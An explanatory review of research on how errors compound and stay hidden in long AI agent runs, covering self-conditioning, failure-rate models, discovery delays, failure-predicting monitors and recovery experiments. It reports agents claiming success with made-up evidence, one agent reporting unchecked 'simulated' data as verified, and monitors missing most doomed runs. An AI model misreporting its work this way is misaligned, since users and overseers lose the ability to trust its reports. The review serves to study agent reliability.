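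Their main result, a sharp fall in success as tasks get longer, is probably overstated too. For the web and operating-system tasks, they lengthened tasks that GPT-5-mini had already completed in a baseline run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, which makes the short versions look easier than they are and the fall look steeper than it is.

### Errors that make new errors more likely

An error can also affect steps that don't use its result. A language model produces each output by continuing a text, and in an agent run that text includes the agent's own earlier steps. If many of those steps are wrong, the most likely continuation may be another wrong step. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*.

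One experiment used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the value, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, told to answer without any written reasoning, each attempted the task 100 times. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69.

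In this task every total depends on the one before, so one mistake makes all the later totals wrong. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn on its own to separate new errors from inherited ones. Suppose the true total is 57, the model has reported 60, and the next word is worth −10. An answer of 50 counts as correct, because the model added the right value to its own total, even though the true total is now 47. Accuracy on this measure still fell in later turns, so the models were making new errors at a rising rate.

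To test whether the longer text alone caused the fall in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were close to perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

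An unnoticed error can make an agent more likely to err on later steps, even unrelated ones, so finding it late can leave more errors to fix. For example, an agent might normally err on 1% of steps, but on 3% when an earlier error is in its context (both rates are invented). If it errs on the first of 63 unrelated steps and nobody notices, it will make an average of 1.9 more errors by the end, compared with 0.6 at its normal rate. Correcting the first error won't correct the others, and someone has to find each of them separately.

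The effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with versions of Qwen3 trained to think through each turn first, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking a model without this training to "think step by step" didn't remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may reward getting the task right over continuing the text in a likely way, or that these models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the text. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to previous answers.

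Today's leading agents generally reason before they act, so self-conditioning may be a much smaller problem for them than it was for the models in the first test. However, the evidence for this comes from one family of models from 2025 on an artificial task. An agent editing a program can't ignore its earlier steps, because it has to work on the files it wrote. Even if it were immune to self-conditioning, it could still build on a wrong result. When GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory, its later steps could all have been competent and the pages would still have been in the wrong place.

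Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic settings. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, looking for descriptions of agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. An agent that can't do the task will also repeat its mistakes, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment, where the researchers changed the history and left the task the same.

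One remedy, telling the models to recheck their previous total at every turn, had mixed results. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the rechecks filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself. A second remedy, showing a model only its most recent turns, worked much better. It suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the last total, whereas an agent on a real project may need a decision from fifty steps ago.

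The second remedy changes the *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and carries out its actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. An error may therefore spread further in one product than in another built on the same model.

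### Does the error rate stay constant during a run?

If errors tend to produce more errors, an agent should become more likely to fail as a task goes on, whereas under the *pⁿ* model the chance of failure should be the same at every step. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. They see this problem as part of the gap between what a model can do in one step and what an agent can reliably finish.

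One candidate came from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the *pⁿ* idea to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

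If the failure rate is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts the 80% lengths at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% lengths, so agents do worse on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

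In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here *S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *λ* sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found *k* to be around 0.6 for the AI models and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% if the failure rate were constant. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of what we would expect if errors led to more errors.

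That conclusion doesn't follow, for a reason Ord himself had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on average. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds on 81% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 41%, where a single constant rate would give 25%. The failure rate seems to fall only because the averages mix two kinds of task.

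Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves like the ones Hamilton and METR fitted can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however good the data. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of a task both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both succeed half the time. METR's data look more like the second case. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Failures cluster in particular tasks, which the *pⁿ* model does not account for.

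If the failure rate per minute were constant, a model would be as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao estimates that for the median of 20 models in METR's newer data, succeeding twice on a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once on a 95-minute task. Success on a two-hour task was therefore less likely than a constant rate would predict, which suggests that the failure rate rises with task length. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates were precise enough to reject a constant or falling rate.

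The evidence is fragile, though. When Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, no strong model in the newer data gave a clear result. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which can't be confirmed from METR's data. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and drafting, and that he checked the proofs and results himself.

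Even a clear rise in the failure rate could have two causes. Errors might compound within a run, or longer tasks might be harder per minute of human time. The robot-arm tasks in Wang and colleagues show how much the second cause could matter. GPT-5 models succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks, 41% at the next length, and 26% and 7% at the two lengths after that. If each added task had an independent 93% chance of success, the rate would fall to 41% only after about 12 tasks, far more than the study added. But the agent wrote its whole plan before the robot moved, so it couldn't have been reacting to failed actions. The longer plans must have been harder to get right. To tell the two causes apart, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths, running each version repeatedly and planting errors in some of the runs.

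## How long errors in agent runs stay hidden

An error can keep spoiling the steps that depend on it until someone or something notices it. Zhao and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of how long that takes. They studied more than a thousand failures, including the run in which GPT-5 built a website in the wrong directory.

### When failed runs went wrong

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. Each task has tests for the finished result. Zhao and colleagues combined seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three harnesses to make 21 systems. They kept the 89 tasks that all 21 had attempted. This left 1,794 usable runs, of which 1,184 failed. For each failed run, the model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels.

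Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and showed the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through.

In the median failed run, the agent had one step to correct its decisive error before the run became unrecoverable, even though the first two medians are five steps apart. Three invented runs show how both figures can be true. Suppose the decisive errors come at steps 2, 7 and 12, and the same runs become unrecoverable at steps 12, 8 and 13. The medians are steps 7 and 12, but the gaps within the runs are 10, 1 and 1 steps, with a median of 1. The real gaps varied widely. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs, or 20%, stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

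The figure of about ten steps between the decisive error and the first sign has the same weakness, because it compares two medians rather than the two moments within each run. It also leaves out the 28% of failed runs in which Zhao and colleagues found no observable error signals. The error in those runs was presumably still hidden when they ended, so including them would probably make the typical delay longer. The delay may also depend on the kind of work. In computer-use runs, which the next section covers, the median was 17 steps.

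Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 other runs, which ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of problems with the surrounding software. If agents in some of those runs were stuck on an old error until their time ran out, the data are missing some of the longest delays.

The models date from 2025, and the 21 systems passed only 19% to 45% of the tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of tasks at the first attempt on a later version of the benchmark. A stronger agent may avoid many of the early mistakes that made these runs fail. Its remaining failures could then start later or be harder to see, and we can't tell which from the 2025 data.

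### What "past recovery" means

Zhao and colleagues use the label to mean only that they saw no recovery after that point in the run. Every failed run has such a point, because a run that fully recovered would have passed.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of noticing and fixing an error at each step, however old the error is. After 20 steps, about 12% of runs will still contain the error. If the runs end there, those 12% fail, and a reviewer can label a step in each one after which the agent never recovered. But the chance of recovery was the same at every step, so we can't conclude from such a label that delay made recovery less likely.

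The annotators also worked in hindsight. Someone who knows that a run failed may see step 6 as the point after which it could not recover. If the agent had happened to check its directory at step 15 and moved the files, the same step would look like brief confusion.

The two annotators agreed closely on the three moments, with a kappa of at least 0.94 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But both worked from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which may have made them more likely to agree. When Rahman and colleagues asked that model to find the first mistake in failed Terminal-Bench runs, it identified the exact step in only 25% of them and came within three steps in 42%. This doesn't show that the labels are wrong, because the first mistake is not always the decisive error and people corrected the drafts, but it is a reason to treat the exact step numbers as approximate.

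Some failures may not have a single decisive error. Zhao and colleagues assigned one to each failed run, but Rahman and colleagues, who studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and science, found no single turning point in about 43% of the failures. Those runs went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions, so it is hard to say when the discovery delay began.

### Causes and wasted work

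In 58% of the failed runs, Zhao and colleagues judged that the agent already had, or could easily have checked, the information it needed to avoid the decisive error. The largest group of these, 31% of all failures, began with an untested assumption about the task or the computer, as in the website run. Another 15% of failures began when the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement. In the rest of the 58%, the agent misread output, disregarded evidence or acted before making a basic check. In 33% of failures the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the task, and in 9% the main cause was an outside obstacle. Failure to use or check available information was the largest category in all 21 systems, accounting for 44% to 80% of failures.

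The cause of an error helps to explain how long it stays hidden. An agent that lacks a skill may produce commands that visibly fail, but one with a false assumption can carry out every later step competently, so those steps give little hint of the error.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did with the steps that remained after recovery was lost:

| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
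|---|---|---|---|
| Running checks that could no longer change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairing the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same failed approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with made-up evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected a symptom of the error but not its cause. An earlier warning would have saved the steps spent on those repairs only if it had also identified the right cause.

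When an agent makes up evidence, an error can stay hidden after the run ends, because the person who receives the work has a false reason to trust it. Agents did this at some point in 26% of the failed runs, including runs where it was not the main behaviour. In 84% of cases it began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

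Recovery took a median of five steps in successful runs, compared with 12 for the attempts in failed runs. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents should limit how long they spend on a repair. The comparison supports that advice less strongly than it appears to, because a successful repair ends when it works, while a failed one continues until the agent gives up or the run stops. Failed repairs would therefore tend to be longer even if the chance of success didn't fall as the repair went on.

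A similar bias affects another of their comparisons. Error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one before losing the chance of recovery in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. In a successful run the agent never loses that chance, so a response at any point counts, whereas in a failed run only responses up to about step 12 count, and the first signal often came later. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how agents treated the signals, but we can't tell how much.

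### Monitors that read only the start of a run

An outside observer might catch errors that the agent misses. Zhao and colleagues tested this by showing another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opening part of a run without the outcome and asking whether the run was already past recovery. They used 2,659 partial runs, taken from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time. But when given only the name of the task, it caught just 18% of the partial runs that were already past recovery, and when also given the main requirements, it caught 29%. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures while the run could still recover.

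Knowing the requirements helped most with errors that leave little trace in the agent's behaviour, since a log can look normal to a reader who doesn't know what the finished work should contain. Detection rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false assumptions, but only from 38% to 42% for outside obstacles, which tend to cause visible problems.

The scores are low partly because the monitor had to reproduce a label assigned by people who could see the whole run. If it spotted an error at step 10 and judged, perhaps correctly, that the agent could still fix it, the test counted that as a miss.

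Published results for other monitors are much better, but they can be misleading. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. Without looking at any of the runs, a predictor can give every run of the first task a low risk of failure and every run of the second a high one. It then scores 0.90 on a common measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among runs of the same task, it scores exactly 0.5, because it predicts only from the task's difficulty and can't identify which runs have gone wrong.

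Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model. In 67,074 runs by a Qwen3 coding model, their predictor of failure did no better than guessing from turn 2 through turn 20. In about 80,000 runs by older Llama 3 models, its score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. In their simulations, stopping doubtful runs early let an agent solve more tasks on the same budget only if the score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

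A predictor's poor score after two turns doesn't show that an error is hidden, since the agent may not have made it yet. The poor scores after twenty turns are better evidence of hidden errors, because many of the failed runs had probably gone wrong by then. But these predictors used features such as message lengths, repeated actions and word counts, so a person who understood the task might have seen more.

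### Evidence that agents had but did not use

A run sometimes already contains the information that would expose an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass messages to one another. In one system, Magentic-One, a lead agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Most tasks were questions that required research.

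For each run, a Claude model looked for the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs where the position could be compared, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The failure appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or 18 steps later in Magentic-One, whose runs were longer. However, Wang, Wen and colleagues date the failure to the step where the system gave its wrong final answer or stopped. That is normally near the end of a run, so the gap mostly reflects how early the errors came and doesn't measure when somebody could first have noticed them.

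The data on contradicting evidence are more useful here. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. No agent acted on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In 41 of those 60, the agents never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

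The study includes only failures, so it doesn't show that agents ignore 88% of the evidence against their errors. Suppose 1,000 runs each contain an error and evidence against it, and the agents act on the evidence and succeed in 900 runs but ignore it and fail in the other 100. A study of only the failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, although they used it in 90% of all the runs.

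An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents tried some remedy in 34, but no remedy completely removed the error. Typically, an agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief. Here too, a collection of failures would mostly leave out runs in which the remedy worked.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to rescue 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the researchers expected the agents to repeat it. They didn't test these judgments by rerunning any of the systems. A language model can choose differently the second time, so a fresh attempt might have rescued some of the 56 and failed to rescue some of the 35.

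The annotation is the study's main weakness. One instance of Claude read each run, and no person checked a sample of its records. It rated its confidence as high for only 38 runs. For the 88 runs that had human labels, it chose the same step as the human in 40 and came within one step in 52. Some disagreement is natural, since the human labels mark the decisive error and Claude looked for the earliest one. The runs were also not a random sample, and the tasks ran in closed test environments.

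In 55% of the Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the lead agent, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The agents in these runs might have found their errors later if the runs had continued.

### Why errors stay hidden

A wrong action often produces the same response as a right one. GPT-5's failed command in the website run produced no message, but many successful commands don't produce one either. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe agents that gave a tool a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, instead of real information, and the tool reported success.

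*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much a clear error message helps agents notice a problem. Six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel service and a trading account. In most trials, one tool call returned either an explicit error or a believable but false result, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91% of trials and the false results in 59%. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so in some of the 59% they may have reported a problem without detecting the false result.

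Telling the agent to check each result didn't help. The two Claude models that Kraishan tested with this instruction noticed 60.6% of the false results without it and 59.6% with it. The experiment counted only problems that agents mentioned in writing, so it would have missed any that they noticed but didn't mention. It also used fairly small or old models and planted the faults in the tools. Agents may find their own mistakes harder to catch, because they already expect the results those mistakes produce.

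Agents also tend to keep a belief once they have acted on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a run, separate from their 95, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations during the run showed what had happened, but the agent never checked whether it had asked the right person.

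Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing had visibly broken, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Even a deliberate check can fail if it relies on the mistaken belief that caused the error, as when the agent without sudo checked the access rules on the wrong directory.

Tests can expose an error that the agent's own reasoning misses, if they run while the agent can still respond. In the software engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because they learned what to fix from failing tests and error messages. In Terminal-Bench runs, where they had less of this feedback, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The tasks differed in other ways too, and Rahman and colleagues call this comparison directional because it rests on smaller samples. Their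 paper is an unfinished draft with placeholders for some results.

Tests that run only after the agent has stopped can reveal a failure, but they can't shorten the time an error stays hidden during the run. The last step of a failed run may also show no sign of the failure. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software engineering and Terminal-Bench runs ended on a step that was correct when judged by itself.

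Some errors also pass the final test. In Kraishan's experiment, false results barely changed the final state of the simulated systems. That state matched the final state of a normal run in 60% of trials, while two normal runs of the same task matched each other in 63%. False results were more likely to affect what the agent told the user. If an agent receives a wrong account balance and passes it on, the account doesn't change, so a test that checks only the account will find no error.

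## Whether agents recover less often when an error is found later

To find out whether errors become harder to recover from as they age, researchers have to restart runs at chosen points and see what the agents do. Researchers can't infer this from the point at which Zhao and colleagues labelled a coding run as past recovery. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted runs with computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading screenshots, clicking, typing and, in some cases, running commands. They rebuilt real failed runs at up to six points after the error and let an agent take over at each one, without warning it that anything was wrong.

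### Taking over failed runs

The tasks use a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, a bank, a calendar and online shops. Hu and colleagues joined short tasks into longer ones, so that the answer to one became an input to the next. They recorded the correct value at every stage so they could trace a failure to the step that caused it. In one run, an agent had to order a trophy for each award category in a document. The document listed ten categories, but the agent counted nine and ordered nine trophies.

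Six agents produced 619 failed runs across 100 of these tasks. Annotators identified the error in each run. They defined it as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. Software then replayed the recorded actions up to 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error, a distance that Hu and colleagues call the *takeover depth*. Each agent took over only its own failed runs. It received the earlier steps as its history, could take up to 100 more steps, and had three attempts.

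The table shows three results, all in percent. *Awareness* is how often the agent recognized a problem in the earlier work within its first three passages of reasoning after taking over. The *rubric score* is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. *Completion* is the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts met every requirement. Hu and colleagues accessed the large models used by the first three agents through an online service and ran the other three agents' models themselves.

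| Agent | Measure | Depth 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | Awareness | 20.1 | 26.7 | 32.3 | 28.6 | 16.2 | 21.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | Rubric score | 65.3 | 67.7 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 68.5 | 54.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | Completion | 20.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Awareness | 18.9 | 44.0 | 39.1 | 22.7 | 18.8 | 27.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rubric score | 35.3 | 24.0 | 29.5 | 38.5 | 48.1 | 36.4 |
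| Claude Opus 4.8 | Completion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | Awareness | 13.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | Rubric score | 39.2 | 41.7 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 41.5 | 36.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | Completion | 11.6 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Awareness | 24.7 | 28.3 | 30.3 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 21.8 |
| EvoCUA-32B | Rubric score | 25.6 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
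| EvoCUA-32B | Completion | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Awareness | 25.8 | 21.4 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Rubric score | 8.4 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Completion | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Awareness | 26.1 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 19.4 |
| OpenCUA-72B | Rubric score | 6.0 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
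| OpenCUA-72B | Completion | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Awareness never exceeded 44.0% and completion never exceeded 25.5%, so these agents rarely recovered without help. But recovery did not decline steadily with depth. The three large models all completed more cases at depth 20 than at depth 0, then did worse at depth 25, as did EvoCUA-32B. The other two agents completed almost no cases even at depth 0, so their completion rates could not fall much.

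EvoCUA-32B comes closest to a steady decline, from 6.4% at depth 0 to 2.3% at depth 25. If its cases were spread across the depths like the full set, those rates represent about ten successes out of 164 and one or two out of 63, a difference that could be chance. The large models failed less often, so they have fewer cases, with 69 for GPT 5.5, 139 for Claude and 175 for Kimi-K3 across all six depths. Claude's best completion rate, 7.7%, could be a single success in 13 cases. One of GPT 5.5's rates is 20.1%, which no whole number of successes in 69 or fewer cases can produce, so its rates can't be simple shares of its cases.

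Hu and colleagues also recorded how long each error took to become explicit in the original run. The median was 17 steps, and 78% of errors took at least three. In one run, a user asked Kimi-K3 to order his usual meal. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 and carried on until step 43, when it wrongly reported that it had finished. In 60% of the runs where the error became explicit, as in this one, the first evidence came at the final step, so the delay was the number of steps left after the error. Longer tasks would probably have produced longer delays.

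### What else changes with takeover depth

The number of cases falls from 602 at depth 0 to 443, 373, 328, 273 and 231 at depth 25, because Hu and colleagues left out a case if the run had ended or the error had become explicit before the depth being tested. The cases at depth 25 therefore involve only errors that can stay hidden for at least 25 steps, while those at depth 0 also include errors that show up at once.

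This selection alone could make recovery seem to decline. Suppose half of all errors show up quickly and half stay hidden, and at every depth agents recover from 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. Completion would fall from 12.5% at depth 0 to 5% at depth 25, because only the hidden errors would be left. If the hidden errors came from easier tasks, completion could rise instead. Following the 231 late cases back through the earlier depths would largely remove this problem.

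The agents also kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so at depth 25 they could no longer see the screen on which the error occurred. Between depths 20 and 25, awareness rose for GPT 5.5 and Claude while completion fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences of the error had become easier to see, but the agent had to work out the cause without the original evidence. That is plausible for those two models, but awareness and completion both fell for Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, and the cases changed between the two depths. If the missing screenshot does explain the drop, an agent whose harness kept 50 screenshots, or notes on its earlier decisions, might not do worse until much later.

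Two features of the test favour late takeovers. The rubric covers the whole run, so an agent that takes over later inherits more finished work, some of it correct. The agent also gets 100 more steps no matter how many were already used, whereas under a fixed total limit it would have fewer left the later it took over.

The low completion rates don't isolate the harm done by inherited errors. GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the original short tasks in at least one of three attempts from a clean start. But the joined tasks are longer, and the test includes only joined tasks that the agent had already failed, so the agent might have failed many of them again even without inheriting an error.

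Takeover depth also differs from discovery delay, because nobody told the agents about the error. An agent that took over at depth 0 and first suspected a problem 15 steps later had a longer discovery delay than one that took over at depth 10 and noticed immediately. Agents rarely recovered unaided from these errors at any depth, but the experiment did not test whether a late warning would help them less than an early one.

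### Noticing an error, locating it and repairing it

An agent may fail to recover from an error because it doesn't notice the error, notices a symptom but can't find the source, or can't make the repair. Delay could make an error easier to notice, because its effects have spread, but harder to locate, because many steps have followed it.

Hu and colleagues found that noticing the problem made little difference in the computer-use runs. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of attempts passed an automatic check when the agent had recognized the problem, compared with 12.2% when it had not. Many agents identified a problem but left the faulty data unchanged or repaired only some of its consequences. The measure of awareness covers only an agent's first three passages of reasoning, so some of the successful "unaware" agents may have noticed the error later.

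Those pass rates can't be compared with the completion rates in the table, because a language model judged each requirement for the table. Even if every agent had performed at its best depth, average completion in at least one of three attempts would be only 10.8%, which is lower than the automatic check's pass rate for single attempts, so the two scoring methods evidently disagree. In a separate comparison on 80 tasks, the judging model graded five of the 20 tasks that people had passed as failures, so the table probably understates completion somewhat.

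Training also helped more with noticing errors than with repairing them. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. On the same test cases, the model's average awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while completion rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, separated the three obstacles more directly by varying how much help an agent received. They collected 129 errors that ten models had made in simulated customer service, in sequences of scripted requests, and in tasks across personal apps. In one customer-service run, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded. Dokme and colleagues restored each situation immediately after the error and had 12 models continue from there under four conditions:

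- with no help;
- with a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake;
- with the location of the mistake;
- with a repair plan, which described the error and gave a tested way to undo it if they knew of one.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model corrected the error, followed by the percentage in which it fully recovered. To fully recover, the model also had to finish the task, leave protected data intact and, in customer service, tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-5.4-mini did not attempt the 54 errors in personal apps.

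| Model | No help | Told of the error | Told where it was | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21 / 16 | 21 / 15 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 4 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 11 / 4 |
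| gpt-oss-20b | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| All models | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 5 |

Telling most models about the error or its location barely helped, but giving them a plan did help. GPT-6.1-sol was a partial exception. In customer service, it fully recovered in 21% of runs without help, 24% when told about the error, 29% when told its location, and 34% when given a plan. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b often told the user about the error, but it corrected none of the customer-service errors.

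The location might matter more for an old error. Every model in this experiment took over immediately after the wrong action, so it had hardly any later work to search.

The rates are also low partly because some errors had no available fix. Before testing the models, Dokme and colleagues had found a working fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 were impossible to fix. They couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. But the models missed many fixes that did exist. In customer service and scripted requests, the best model fully recovered from only 54% of the errors with a known fix, even with a plan. No model ever corrected 12 of the 57 errors known to be fixable.

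In a further test, agents often failed to correct an error even when told how. Ten open models worked on 18 fixable errors from the scripted requests, with 180 runs under each condition. They corrected the error in four runs without help, in 48 with a plan, and in 74 when the plan listed the exact commands to enter. When the software made the correction, they finished the task in 83 runs. They finished only 64 when they started the same tasks from the beginning, with no error to correct. Many of their failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks for these models more than lasting damage from the errors.

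### Whether a fix still exists later, and what recovery costs

Delay would matter a great deal if errors were fixable at first and became unfixable later. Dokme and colleagues looked for this in 30 of the original runs on scripted requests by examining the stored data after each step. To identify exactly when an error became unfixable, they had to find a fix that worked just before an action and prove from the software's code that no fix existed just after it. In nine runs, the wrong action itself made the error unfixable. In 14, a fix still existed at the end of the run. They couldn't reach a conclusion about the remaining seven.

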